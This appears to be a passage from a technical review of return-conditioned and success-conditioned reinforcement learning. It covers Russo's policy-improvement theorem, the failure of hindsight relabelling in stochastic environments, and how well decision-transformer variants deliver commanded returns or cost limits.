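A method can predict value without having all the problems of Q-learning. ESPER and RECAP fit their value networks to complete recorded returns, so the training targets do not depend on the networks' own estimates. Neither method searches for the action with the highest estimated value. However, the estimates describe how well the policies in the data would do from each situation, not how well the best policy would do. RECAP therefore needs new practice data and a new round of value estimates to keep improving.

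The user also loses some control over the outcome. ESPER still accepts a desired average return, but in dichotomy of control the algorithm selects the command, and RECAP's command can only be "better" or "worse". The threshold between those two labels depends on the task and on how well the robot was performing when it collected the data, so their meaning is not fixed. A user cannot use them to ask a robot to fold a shirt in exactly three minutes.

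## The case that conditioning is cautious improvement, once and repeatedly

An agent commanded to earn a particular return may choose actions that sometimes earn it but have a low average return. This problem disappears when the user cares only about whether an attempt succeeds. In *success conditioning*, an agent imitates the actions found in trajectories that met a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether a robot folded a shirt. Daniel Russo proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this cannot make the policy worse, even in a stochastic environment.

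### A step whose size depends on the data

Let π₀ be the behaviour policy. V(s) is its chance of success from state s, and Q(s, a) is that chance when the next action is a. The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s). Bayes' rule gives the success-conditioned policy, π₊, just as it did for return commands:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s) = π₀(a | s) × (1 + A(s, a) / V(s)).

Luck does no harm here, because Q(s, a) already averages over it.

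Russo showed that π₊ is also the exact solution of a trust-region problem, the kind of problem behind TRPO: find the policy with the largest estimated gain among those close to the old one. In this case the problem is to

maximise Σ d(s) A(s, π) subject to Σ d₊(s) χ²(s) ≤ Σ d₊(s) I(s),

where the sums run over states. A(s, π) is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in state s, d(s) is the average number of visits to s per episode, and d₊(s) is the same average for successful episodes only. The chi-squared divergence χ²(s) measures how much the policy changes in state s:

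χ²(s) = Σ π₀(a | s) × (π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1)²,

with the sum over actions. TRPO's user chooses how much change to allow, but here the data determine the limit through I(s), which Russo calls *action-influence*:

I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / average of Q(s, a))².

Both statistics are taken over the actions π₀ chooses. Action-influence is zero if all those actions are equally likely to succeed, and large if the choice of action matters a lot.

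For the success-conditioned policy, three quantities are exactly equal in every state:

A(s, π₊) / V(s) = χ²(s) = I(s).

The relative improvement from acting better once equals the amount of policy change, χ², and both equal the action-influence, I. The formula for π₊ gives π₊/π₀ − 1 = A/V, so χ² is the average of (A/V)² under π₀, which equals I. The average advantage under π₊ is the average of (1 + A/V) × A under π₀. Since A averages zero under π₀, this reduces to the average of A²/V. Dividing by V gives the relative improvement, which also equals I.

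The new policy also acts better at later steps, so its true relative improvement from each state is at least I(s), which is never negative.

Russo illustrates the weakness of the method with a bandit, a task with a single decision whose options researchers call arms. One arm succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. The behaviour policy picks each arm half the time, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Among its successes, the better arm accounts for 50.5%, and the new policy picks that arm with the same probability. Its success rate is

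0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005.

Always choosing the better arm would give 0.505, so this step achieves only 1% of the possible improvement. The action-influence is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, which matches the relative improvement.

The step can also be large. In the earlier example with a good but rarely chosen action, conditioning on success raised the success rate from about 2% to 50%. The action-influence was about 24, and the success rate rose by about 24 times its original value.

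The method is cautious mainly about rare actions. Suppose the behaviour policy took an action once in 10,000 decisions. If the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the behaviour policy is limited to 1, it can raise that action's probability to about 1%. With the same limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it can raise it to about 16%. The chi-squared limit restricts dropping actions less than it restricts making rare ones more likely, so the new policy can choose one action every time if the behaviour policy chose it often enough.

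The identity also makes training easier to check, because a small chi-squared divergence between the two policies means that the policy has hardly improved. Computing the divergence requires only the policies' action probabilities in states from the successful trajectories, whereas measuring improvement directly requires new attempts and someone to judge them.

All of this assumes that the network learns π₊ exactly. Russo also shows that if transitions are deterministic and the network's loss on successful trajectories exceeds the lowest possible loss by Δ, its success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most √(Δ/2). An excess loss of 0.02 could therefore change the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. In the bandit, the excess loss would have to be below five billionths to guarantee an error smaller than the improvement. The claim that conditioning cannot make the policy worse applies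 to the ideal update, and a real network could easily lose more than such a small step gains.

### Raising the bar for success

Many tasks produce a range of returns instead of a success or a failure. One can convert these returns to successes or failures by scaling them to lie between 0 and 1, then labelling each episode a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. An episode with a scaled return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being labelled a success. The average label equals the average scaled return, so the objective is unchanged and the guarantee still applies.

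In practice, researchers more often use *return thresholding*, which counts an episode as a success if its return exceeds a chosen level. Filtered cloning does this when it keeps the best 10% of trajectories, and RECAP's cut-off for a positive advantage is a similar device. Russo compares the gain from thresholding with the gain from the faithful labels:

gain with threshold / gain with faithful labels = √(I_threshold / I_faithful) × correlation.

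The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two definitions of success. A threshold can help by separating good actions from mediocre ones more sharply, but it does harm if it favours the wrong actions. If the correlation is negative, the average return falls.

Russo's example is a bandit with 100 arms that the behaviour policy chooses equally often. Ninety-nine ordinary arms give an average reward of 0.5, but their individual rewards are often close to 0 or 1. One special arm reliably gives about 0.9. The table uses a simplified version in which all the ordinary arms have the same reward distribution, taken from the middle of Russo's range.

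| Definition of success | Special arm succeeds | Ordinary arm succeeds | New policy picks special arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour policy) | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful labels | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 more than doubles the improvement, because the special arm nearly always meets it and most pulls of the ordinary arms don't. A threshold of 0.99 makes the policy worse than the behaviour policy, because the volatile arms sometimes give a reward of almost 1 and the reliable arm rarely does. This is the same mistake as the gambling agent's, but the example also explains why asking for somewhat more than the average return often works.

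### Repeating the step with one criterion

If a single step is small, one can collect new trajectories with the improved policy and repeat the step. Russo's theorem implies that no exact round makes the policy worse, but it did not show whether repeated rounds lead to the best policy. The method doesn't force the agent to explore, so progress might stall.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes takes. The main condition is that the initial policy has some chance of success from every state. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because each round only multiplies the existing probabilities.

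Convergence can be slow. In Russo's two-armed bandit, the odds of choosing the better arm after k rounds are (0.505/0.495)^k to 1, so the agent chooses it 73% of the time after 50 rounds and needs about 230 rounds to reach 99%. For longer tasks with discounted rewards, Brun and Sun proved that the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best value grows no faster than 1/ε^p, where p depends on the task and may be very large. With value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming, the number grows only with log(1/ε). Their bounds describe the worst case, so typical tasks may need fewer rounds. Brun and Sun also consider the slow pace partly an advantage because it avoids drastic changes in behaviour.

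Russo also showed that if an agent takes one small training step on its successful trajectories and then collects new ones, the update points in the same direction as that of REINFORCE, a policy gradient method. But success conditioning allows many training steps on the same data. Its target, π₊, depends only on the policy that collected the data, so the data remain valid while the network learns.

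### Retraining on many commands

Upside-down reinforcement learning, unlike this procedure, gives its agent many different commands, and every trajectory helps to train the responses to all of them.

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, studied a version in which the command is a state to reach. In their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, the agent draws a random goal and tries to reach it. Hindsight labelling then treats each state the agent reached as the goal of the actions that led to it. The network trains on these examples from all episodes so far, and the cycle repeats.

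The agent's aim is to be at the goal when time runs out, not to get there as quickly as possible. This justifies the labels, because even a roundabout route is a valid example of how to be at a place after exactly that many steps. In the experiments, the agents still learned fairly direct routes.

Ghosh and colleagues tested goal-conditioned supervised learning on five simulated tasks: moving between rooms, pushing an object, landing a spacecraft, opening a door, and turning an object with a robotic claw. They compared it with PPO and with a value-based method that uses hindsight experience replay. Their method did best by a wide margin on pushing and the claw, and fell slightly behind PPO only on the door. Its results also varied less than the value-based method's across nine combinations of network size and training frequency. Learning was much slower when a fixed policy collected all the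 data, so repeatedly collecting data with the updated policy mattered in practice.

The theory behind the repetition was weaker. Ghosh and colleagues proved that

J(π) ≥ J_train(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C,

where J is the chance of ending at the commanded goal, J_train is the training objective, T is the number of steps, and C does not depend on the new policy. α is the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and the old one's. With 50 steps, an α of just 0.01 makes the middle term 0.98, almost the whole range of J. Training can therefore raise the right-hand side without raising the agent's success rate. Their stronger theorem, which says that the best fit to the relabelled data is also the best policy, requires a deterministic environment and data in which every action has some probability.

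### How retraining can spoil a good policy

In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) found a simple task in which retraining makes the best policy worse. The agent makes one move and ends up on either the left or the right. Each action leads to its intended side 60% of the time and to the other side otherwise. Half the commands ask for the left and half for the right.

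The best policy always aims for the commanded place and succeeds 60% of the time. In 1,000 episodes with this policy, the typical counts are:

| Action | Ended on the left | Ended on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Aim left (500 episodes) | 300 | 200 |
| Aim right (500 episodes) | 200 | 300 |

Hindsight labelling treats all 500 episodes that ended on the left as examples of how to get there, even though the agent had aimed right and missed in 200 of them. The retrained agent therefore aims left only 60% of the time when commanded to go left, and it succeeds with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. More rounds of training don't change this, and starting from a random policy leads to the same result. Despite the word "diverge" in the title, training in this example converges, but to the wrong policy.

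Štrupl and colleagues proved that similar failures occur in a wide class of stochastic environments. If two goals are one step away and need different actions, and every action has some chance of reaching either goal, then exact retraining of this kind cannot converge to the best policy.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explained the failure by splitting each round into two steps. If β(a | s, e) is the old policy under command e and p(e | s) is the probability that the agent was following that command when in state s, the steps are

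β(a | s) = Σ β(a | s, e) p(e | s), with the sum over commands, and

π(a | s, e) ∝ β(a | s) × Q(s, a, e).

The first line averages the old policies for all commands into one. The second raises the probability of actions that are good for command e, as success conditioning does. This step always improves on the averaged policy, but it may not make up for what the averaging lost. Eysenbach and colleagues also constructed a case in which the policy keeps getting worse each round, and more data or a larger network would not help.

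Averaging matters little when different commands lead the agent to different states or require similar actions. It does the most harm when commands require different actions in the same state, especially if one command is much more common. In a navigation test, Eysenbach and colleagues commanded one goal nine times as often as another. The agent became nearly optimal at reaching the common goal but not the rare one.

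Their remedy is to train a second network that copies the average behaviour without a command, and then to use the policy

π_new(a | s, e) ∝ β(a | s, e) × π(a | s, e) / β(a | s).

The ratio of the two trained networks is proportional to Q(s, a, e), and it now multiplies the old policy for the same command. CFGRL, the robot-control method from the previous section, uses a similar ratio. In the two-place example, an agent that starts by choosing at random and uses this remedy would aim for the commanded place 60% of the time after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three. The full convergence proof also requires discarding a trajectory if the agent would have acted very differently under the new label, but Eysenbach and colleagues left this step out of their main experiments.

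On the original tasks from Ghosh and colleagues, the remedy improved the median result by only 3%. When Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the distribution of actions, the median improvement was 149%, and when they skewed the distribution of goals, it was 62%. They suggest that the original benchmarks may be accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform. This would explain why goal-conditioned supervised learning worked so well in 2019 despite having no general guarantee.

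### Deterministic environments and their neighbours

The two-place example depends on actions sometimes missing. If they never missed, every episode that ended on the left would have begun with aiming left, whatever the command was. Averaging would change the number of examples of each action, but no wrong action would appear under either label.

Štrupl and Szehr proved that repeated training converges to the best policy in deterministic environments. They treated upside-down reinforcement learning, goal-conditioned supervised learning and a simplified online decision transformer as versions of one algorithm. Return commands fit this framework if the state includes a running total of the rewards, because achieving the commanded return then means reaching a state with that total.

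Their guarantee for nearly deterministic environments has more conditions. It covers how often the agent carries out commands successfully after any fixed number of rounds. In the two-place task, if actions miss 1% of the time, retraining gives a success rate of 98.02%, when the best possible is 99%. If actions miss 10% of the time, retraining gives 82%, and the best possible is 90%.

Štrupl and Szehr established the guarantee for an unlimited number of rounds in two special cases. In the first, the starting states and commands cover enough of the possibilities. In the second, the deterministic version of the task has only one optimal policy. They could drop these conditions by mixing some random action into the policy after every round.

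Štrupl and Szehr give an example of a stochastic environment where the success rate appears to jump when the transition probabilities change by a tiny amount. An agent trained in a slightly inaccurate simulator could then perform quite differently from one trained in the real environment. In environments that are close to deterministic, the success rate does not jump, but the action probabilities still can from the second round onwards.

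The proofs also assume a finite number of states, unlimited data, a perfect fit and a fixed mix of commands. The practical algorithm from 2019 keeps its best episodes and raises its commands as it learns. The theorems do not show whether these features help or hurt.

### One success event or many commands

These failures are compatible with Russo's theorem, which compares the new policy with the policy that produced the data. In the two-place task, that policy is the average of the agent's responses to both commands, and it reaches each place 50% of the time. The action-influence is (0.1/0.5)² = 0.04, so the theorem predicts a success rate of 50% × 1.04 = 52%, which is exactly what retraining gives. This is better than the average policy's 50%, but worse than the 60% the agent achieved when it responded perfectly to each command.

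Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the averaging disappears if the agent collects all its new data under a single command. Each round then improves the policy for that command, and exact updates lead to the optimum. The table gives the success rate in the two-place task with and without this restriction.

| Rounds of retraining | One command, random start | Both commands, random start | Both commands, best policy at start |
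|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 53.8% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 55.4% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 59.7% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Russo's analysis also assumes that the criterion for success stays the same from round to round and that the evaluation measures this same criterion. Neither assumption holds for an agent that receives ever higher return commands. If several old policies produced the data, the analysis also requires the state to include the agent's history.

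The online decision transformer comes closer to the single-command case. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, first trained a decision transformer on recorded data and then let it practise. Each practice episode starts with the same command, twice the return of an expert. After each episode, the algorithm relabels the new trajectory with the return it actually earned, swaps it for the oldest trajectory in the buffer, and trains on the buffer. A minimum level of randomness in the actions keeps the agent exploring.

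Zheng and colleagues compared the online decision transformer with IQL, a value-based method, on eight datasets for simulated walking and running robots. After 200,000 steps of practice, the transformer averaged 75.6 and IQL 74.7. The transformer improved by 6.2 points and IQL by 0.7, though IQL started from a higher score. More than half of the transformer's gain came from one Hopper dataset, where its score rose from 67 to 98. On three of the eight datasets, its score changed by less than one point. Zheng and colleagues left open whether the procedure always converges.

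Relabelling was necessary for this supervised training, and without it performance on Hopper soon levelled off at a lower return. Later work has moved back towards conventional reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) adds gradients from off-policy methods during practice. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) replaces the supervised objective altogether and reports better results than earlier online versions. It identifies return relabelling as a critical obstacle for policy gradient methods such as GRPO. These methods compare an action's current probability with its probability when the agent took it, and changing the command afterwards undermines that comparison.

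Practising under one command also makes the agent less able to follow others. Before practice, the return of Zheng and colleagues' Hopper agent rose with the commanded return until the command reached about 0.85 on their scale. After practice, it levelled off at a command of only about 0.1, so nearly every command produced similar behaviour. Their analysis suggests that this happens because training pulls the agent's responses to all the returns earned in practice towards the same policy. The new trajectories all come from the policy under a single high command, but relabelling gives each one the return it happened to earn as its command.

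## Do trained agents deliver the return they are asked for?

After practice, the online decision transformer responded in nearly the same way to every command. Such an agent is good enough for someone who only wants the highest score, but not for other uses of command-conditioned policies. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) want a single model that can play a video game at any level from beginner to expert, or make an animated figure walk when given a low command and run when given a high one. Such a model has to deliver low and middling returns as reliably as high ones.

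### The first tests

Srivastava and colleagues gave a fully trained LunarLander agent a range of desired returns and averaged its returns over 100 episodes for each. The correlation between desired and average achieved returns was about 0.98. The agent could still earn low returns when asked, even though later training had mostly used episodes with returns close to the maximum.

Not every agent could deliver the return it was asked for. Two agents trained on the version of LunarLander that withholds rewards until the last step differed only in their random seed. One followed its commands closely, but the other earned more than 200 under most commands and less only when the desired return was very low. The replay buffer makes such failures more likely because it drops poor episodes as the agent improves, so the network stops seeing examples of how to earn a low return. Srivastava and colleagues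 accepted this trade-off because they wanted high scores.

The environment can also limit how closely an agent's return matches the command. In TakeCover, the fireball game, an agent cannot earn less than about 200, and each further increase is harder to achieve. Asking for higher returns mostly made results vary more between episodes instead of raising the average.

"Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" reports similar sweeps on Atari games and on the D4RL datasets that record a robot policy's training history. For targets up to the highest return in the data, desired and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly on Pong and two of the robots. But a training history is favourable data for this test, because it contains behaviour of widely varying quality and therefore examples for many different commands.

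### Why a high correlation is not enough

Correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line, but any rising line will do. The *return error*, which is the absolute difference between the commanded and the achieved return, measures obedience more directly. Two invented agents show the difference:

| Commanded return | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 140 | 60 |
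| 100 | 150 | 90 |
| 150 | 160 | 160 |
| 200 | 170 | 190 |
| **Correlation** | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| **Average return error** | 45 | 10 |

Agent A has the higher correlation but follows commands far less closely. A real agent shows a similar mismatch in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). When asked for returns of 10, 40 and 80 in a maze, it earned 37.80, 46.85 and 80.16. The correlation is 0.97, close to that of the LunarLander agent, yet it earned nearly four times the lowest return requested.

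Averaging returns over episodes can also hide errors. If an agent is asked for a return of 100 and earns 0 in half its episodes and 200 in the other half, its average matches the command even though every episode misses it by 100.

### How the command gets lost

The training loss depends only on how well the network predicts the recorded action, and the state alone often predicts it well. In a dataset from a single mediocre policy, the recorded actions in a state may be nearly identical, or the return may depend mostly on what happened after the action. In either case, by the Bayes formula for the learned policy, even a perfect network would barely respond to the command.

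Networks can also ignore useful commands. The simplest design joins the state and the command into one list of inputs. Srivastava and colleagues explain that such a network can easily give the command very small weights and still reduce its loss, especially early in training, when the agent's experience is less varied. This design worked in some of their experiments, but its results varied so much between random seeds that good settings were very hard to find.

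A transformer's attention weights add up to 1, so any weight on states and actions leaves less for the returns-to-go, which serve as the command. Tanaka and colleagues examined a decision transformer trained on the learning history of a four-legged robot, and found that its first attention layer gave most of the weight to states and very little to returns.

Attention weights are only a rough guide to what influences a network's output, but the robot's behaviour also suggested that the return-to-go had little or no effect on its actions. For every target, the return-to-go fell in an almost straight line and ended far below zero, because the robot kept earning reward at the same rate after reaching the target.

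### Building the command into the network

Srivastava and colleagues' solution was to let the command multiply the network's response to the state. Their *gated* layer computes

y = f(Vo + q) × σ(Uc + p),

where o is the observation, c is the command, and the network learns U, V, p and q. The function f is an ordinary activation function, while σ produces numbers between 0 and 1. The layer multiplies the two parts element by element, so the command controls how much of each feature of the state gets through.

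In a *bilinear* layer, the command determines the weights themselves:

y = f(W(c)o + b(c)).

The first layer of the tuned LunarLander network had 64 units and received 8 observations, so the two numbers in the command set 64 × 8 = 512 weights. This makes it hard for the network to learn a policy that doesn't depend on the command. Both designs considerably improved reliability across runs. They did not guarantee that an agent would deliver the return it was asked for, since the agent that earned more than 200 under most commands also had a gated layer.

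Tanaka and colleagues redesigned the decision transformer along similar lines. Their Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT) separates the returns-to-go from the states and actions, then combines them in two ways. One is an attention step in which states and actions can attend only to returns, so the returns no longer compete with anything else. The other adjusts each state or action token x using the return-to-go from the same time step:

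x′ = (1 + γ) × normalised x + β,

where small networks compute γ and β from that return-to-go. Like the gated layer, this step makes the command multiply the other inputs.

They compared the two transformers on four simulated robots with three datasets each. The seven targets were evenly spaced between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of returns in the data, on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. On this scale, an agent that ignored its command and always earned 50 would have an average return error of 28.6. The table shows the average error across the four robots:

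| Training data | Decision transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Training history of a mediocre policy | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Mediocre and expert policies | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Mediocre policy only | 28.5 | 20.0 |

With data from only a mediocre policy, the decision transformer was no more accurate than an agent that always earned 50. RADT was more accurate in every comparison, but the quality of the data mattered as much as the design. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the mediocre policy's data gave errors of 36.9 for the decision transformer and 36.3 for RADT. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely uneven distribution of returns in that dataset, and RADT's design did little to make up for the missing examples.

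RADT also had smaller errors than the decision transformer on all four Atari games tested. On Breakout its error was 11.9, compared with 21.8 for the decision transformer, and on Qbert it was 40.7, compared with 184.1. An error above 100 means that the agent missed by more than the distance between the lowest and highest targets. However, the decision transformer's Qbert results varied enormously between its three runs.

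Both of RADT's additions helped. On Hopper, the full model's error was 36% of the decision transformer's. Removing the step-by-step adjustment raised this to 93%, and removing the separate attention step raised it to 59%. RADT took about 28% longer to train than the decision transformer.

### Teaching the network which returns are higher

RADT makes the command harder to ignore, but it is still trained only to copy recorded actions. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) changes the training objective as well. Its method, Q-align DT, uses a value function to check that a higher command leads to a better action.

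During training, the algorithm shifts the returns-to-go by a random amount δ and compares the policy's new action a′ with its original action a. The penalty is

|Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)| if the value moved in the opposite direction to δ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that raising the command by 500 lowers the estimated value of the chosen action from 3,000 to 2,800. The penalty is 200, and training pushes the network towards actions whose estimated value rises with the command. If the value had risen at all, there would be no penalty. The method relies on the order of the values because their exact size is often wrong. The usual loss for copying recorded actions still applies and keeps the policy close to the data.

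Yang and Zhang tested the method on nine D4RL datasets with at least 32 targets per robot. They measured the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, so their figures are not comparable with Tanaka's. They used the same range of targets for all of a robot's datasets, so the highest targets probably exceed any return in the mediocre data. An agent that always scored 50 would have a root mean squared error of about 29.

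| Method | Average error | Error on HalfCheetah, mediocre data |
|---|---|---|
| Q-align DT | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| RADT | 18.6 | 25.2 |
| Decision transformer | 21.4 | 29.2 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 28.9 |
| QT | 34.2 | 28.1 |

QT and QCS are transformers that use a value function to push the policy towards the highest-value actions. They earn high returns, but on average they match the commanded return less closely than an agent that always scores 50, because they tend to earn a lot even when the command is low. A value function therefore helps an agent match the command only if the training uses it for that purpose. Q-align DT had the smallest error on seven of the nine datasets, and RADT had the smallest on the other two, both of them Hopper datasets.

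Most of Q-align DT's improvement came from its new objective, the ordering penalty, which alone reduced the decision transformer's average error from 21.4 to 12.8. Q-align DT also adds a small convolutional layer that combines information from neighbouring time steps. This layer alone reduced the error to 19.3, and the two changes together reduced it to 9.1.

The value function has to keep learning along with the policy. When Yang and Zhang froze it after its initial training, the average error on the mediocre data rose from 9.2 to 28.0. Most of the increase occurred under low commands, where robots often fell within the first few steps and earned almost nothing. Yang and Zhang suspect that low returns come from many different behaviours with similar values, so a value function that reflects only the old data gives a weak, noisy signal about them. The method also has trouble with sparse rewards.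 The rank correlation between estimated values and actual returns was 0.94 on one Hopper dataset but only 0.26 on one AntMaze dataset.

In another test, Yang and Zhang used the return command to control speed. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a suitable return command should produce a particular speed. They set target speeds between 0 and 3 and scored each agent over 200 steps, penalising effort and the gap between actual and target speed. Q-align DT averaged −142, a penalty of about 0.7 per step, while the decision transformer averaged −765, or about 3.8 per step. They could not calculate the right commands in advance, so they tried 40 around each end of the speed range and interpolated between the best ones.

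Pei and colleagues use a value function at run time instead. Their system, Doctor, generates several candidate actions under commands close to the target, estimates the value of each, and carries out the one whose value is closest to the target. For a single decision, they proved that

error ≤ distance from the target to the nearest candidate + 2 × largest error in the value estimates.

More candidates reduce the first term but not the second. On three robots with mediocre data, this selection step reduced the average return error from 26.2 to 16.2 on HalfCheetah, 12.9 to 10.4 on Hopper, and 28.6 to 12.0 on Walker. The bound does not cover whole episodes, where the effects of chance and estimation errors can accumulate.

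### "More than", "less than" and "exactly"

An operator may care only that the return exceeds some level. Schmidhuber had proposed an input for such commands, and *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) tested a version with three settings: more than, exactly and less than. The researchers created training examples by pairing recorded episodes at random and choosing the setting that matched how their returns compared. For instance, if one episode earned 5 and the other 3, the first could be used to train the agent to earn more than 3.

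The simplest task had six actions, with returns of 1 to 6. Given the command "exactly 4", the agent nearly always chose the action that returned 4. Given "less than 4" it tended to choose 3, and given "more than 4" it favoured 6, in both cases the highest return that satisfied the command.

On CartPole the agent also obeyed all three relations, but "more than" produced returns only slightly above the stated number, while "less than" produced returns far below it. Ashley and colleagues think the difference between the two tasks comes from the mix of training examples. In the simple task, the buffer held 100 episodes and filled with high returns, whereas in CartPole it kept every episode. Many returns satisfy a command such as "less than 300", and the operator does not control which one the agent aims for.

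### Adding a limit on cost

Some tasks require an agent to keep a cost low while earning a return. A self-driving car, for example, should make progress without breaking traffic laws. Conventional methods fix the permitted cost before training, and a policy trained for one limit does not adapt to another. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) makes the limit part of the command. The network receives a return-to-go and a *cost-to-go*, which both count down during the episode, and the operator can change either target without retraining.

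Liu and colleagues found that just adding the cost to the inputs could "hardly ensure safety in practice", so they also modified the policy and its training. The resulting agent adapted to different limits and outperformed earlier methods on both safety and reward. But *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that pretrained agents of this type often missed their cost targets in tests. Some exceeded the limit, some were far too cautious, and some did one or the other depending on the target.

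One reason may be that return and cost can conflict. Suppose that a dataset contains three trajectories:

| Return | Cost |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2 |
| 80 | 10 |
| 100 | 30 |

A return of 100 and a cost of 10 both occur in the data, but never together. If the operator commands both, the agent has to miss at least one, and the basic training does not teach it that the cost matters more. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by adding a penalty for cost during training while keeping the cost limit adjustable.

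Hindsight labels also treat the cost as an exact target, whereas the operator means it as a maximum. A trajectory with a cost of 2 is a good example of how to stay below 10, but ordinary labelling uses it only for the command "2". *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead relabels every trajectory within the limit as if its cost were equal to the limit, so all the safe data support the same command. This requires setting the limit before training, which loses some of the flexibility that made cost commands attractive.

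Luck is also a problem, because a reckless drive that avoids a collision by chance can get the same low cost label as a careful one. Liu and colleagues set this aside by assuming that a policy can reliably reproduce any trajectory in the data, though they acknowledge that highly random tasks may contain lucky trajectories with high rewards and low costs. Newer methods, such as the one in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still give the policy both a return-to-go and a cost-to-go.

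### What an operator can choose at run time

An operator can change any quantity the network received as an input during training, such as a return, horizon, relation or cost limit, but adding a new kind of command requires more training.

The operator also has to choose a desired return and a horizon that fit together. Srivastava and colleagues had no clear way to set the horizon in their LunarLander test, so they varied the desired return and kept the horizon at its value from the end of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that choosing a target return is not trivial.

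Some returns can't be reached from a given state. Pei and colleagues define a target as feasible only if some action has an expected return equal to it or arbitrarily close to it. If the only two available actions have expected returns of 20 and 80, a target of 50 is not feasible. The set of feasible targets changes during an episode, and the operator usually doesn't know what it is.

A return command also does not specify how the agent should earn it. A robot can get a low return by running slowly or falling over, and Yang and Zhang observed both, depending on how they trained the value function. Someone who wants a weak but sensible game opponent could face the same problem, since careful beginner's play and absurd blunders may score the same.

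Pei and colleagues also tested Doctor on a medical simulator, where changing the target return made the same policy treat patients more cautiously or more aggressively. The target did not directly set the rate of harmful side effects, so they measured that rate over 1,000 simulated episodes. A clinician who wanted to keep side effects below a certain level would have to find a suitable target by trial and error, or train a policy that takes side effects as a separate command.

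## What happens when a command lies outside the training data?

The tests of obedience in the previous section mostly used returns within the range of the training data. But people who train an agent on recorded behaviour often want it to outperform the recordings. If the best recorded episode earned 100, they may ask for 150, and the network will choose an action even if none could achieve that return.

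The table gives four ways a command can fall outside the data. The first three examples use the four-state environment from earlier. The last uses a simulated task built for *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024), in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each of two keys it collects. In every recorded episode, the agent collected only one key.

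| What the data lack | Example | Can an agent obey? |
|---|---|---|
| The return, from any state | Earn 3 from s₀ | No |
| The return, from this state | Earn 2 from s₁, when only episodes from s₀ earned 2 | No |
| The return and horizon together | Earn 2 from s₀ in two steps | No |
| A combination of familiar parts | Earn 2 by collecting both keys | Yes |

A command's absence from the training data doesn't show whether an agent can carry it out. From s₀, the agent can earn 2 in one step or 1 in two steps, so both numbers in the command "earn 2 in two steps" occur in the data, but no agent can achieve them together. The two-key command specifies a higher return than the agent earned in any recorded episode, yet an agent could achieve it.

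### The hope that an agent will "hit harder"

Srivastava and colleagues explain why a network might cope with new commands. An agent that has hit a ball a few times and observed its speed should learn that a higher speed requires a harder hit. Suppose that forces of 1, 2 and 3 gave speeds of 10, 20 and 30. A network that has learned to divide the desired speed by 10 would respond to a command for 50 with a force of 5.

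The training loss doesn't favour that network, because it only adds up the errors on recorded commands, which here are 10, 20 and 30. A network that gives the right force for those three speeds and a force of 0 for anything higher has the same loss. How a trained network responds to a command for 50 therefore depends on its design and on how training went. Even if it outputs a force of 5, the motor may not be able to produce it.

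Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that a network can learn about high returns from examples with low ones if the set of policies it can represent is small and suitably structured. The ball example works because the structure is simple and the network has learned it. In other tasks, the pattern in the low returns may not hold at higher ones.

### Commands above the best recorded return

In the original decision transformer paper, Chen and colleagues report that on some Atari games, such as Seaquest, they could prompt the network with returns higher than any in the data, and they concluded that it can sometimes extrapolate. The result is encouraging but modest, because the Seaquest agent still scored far below a professional player.

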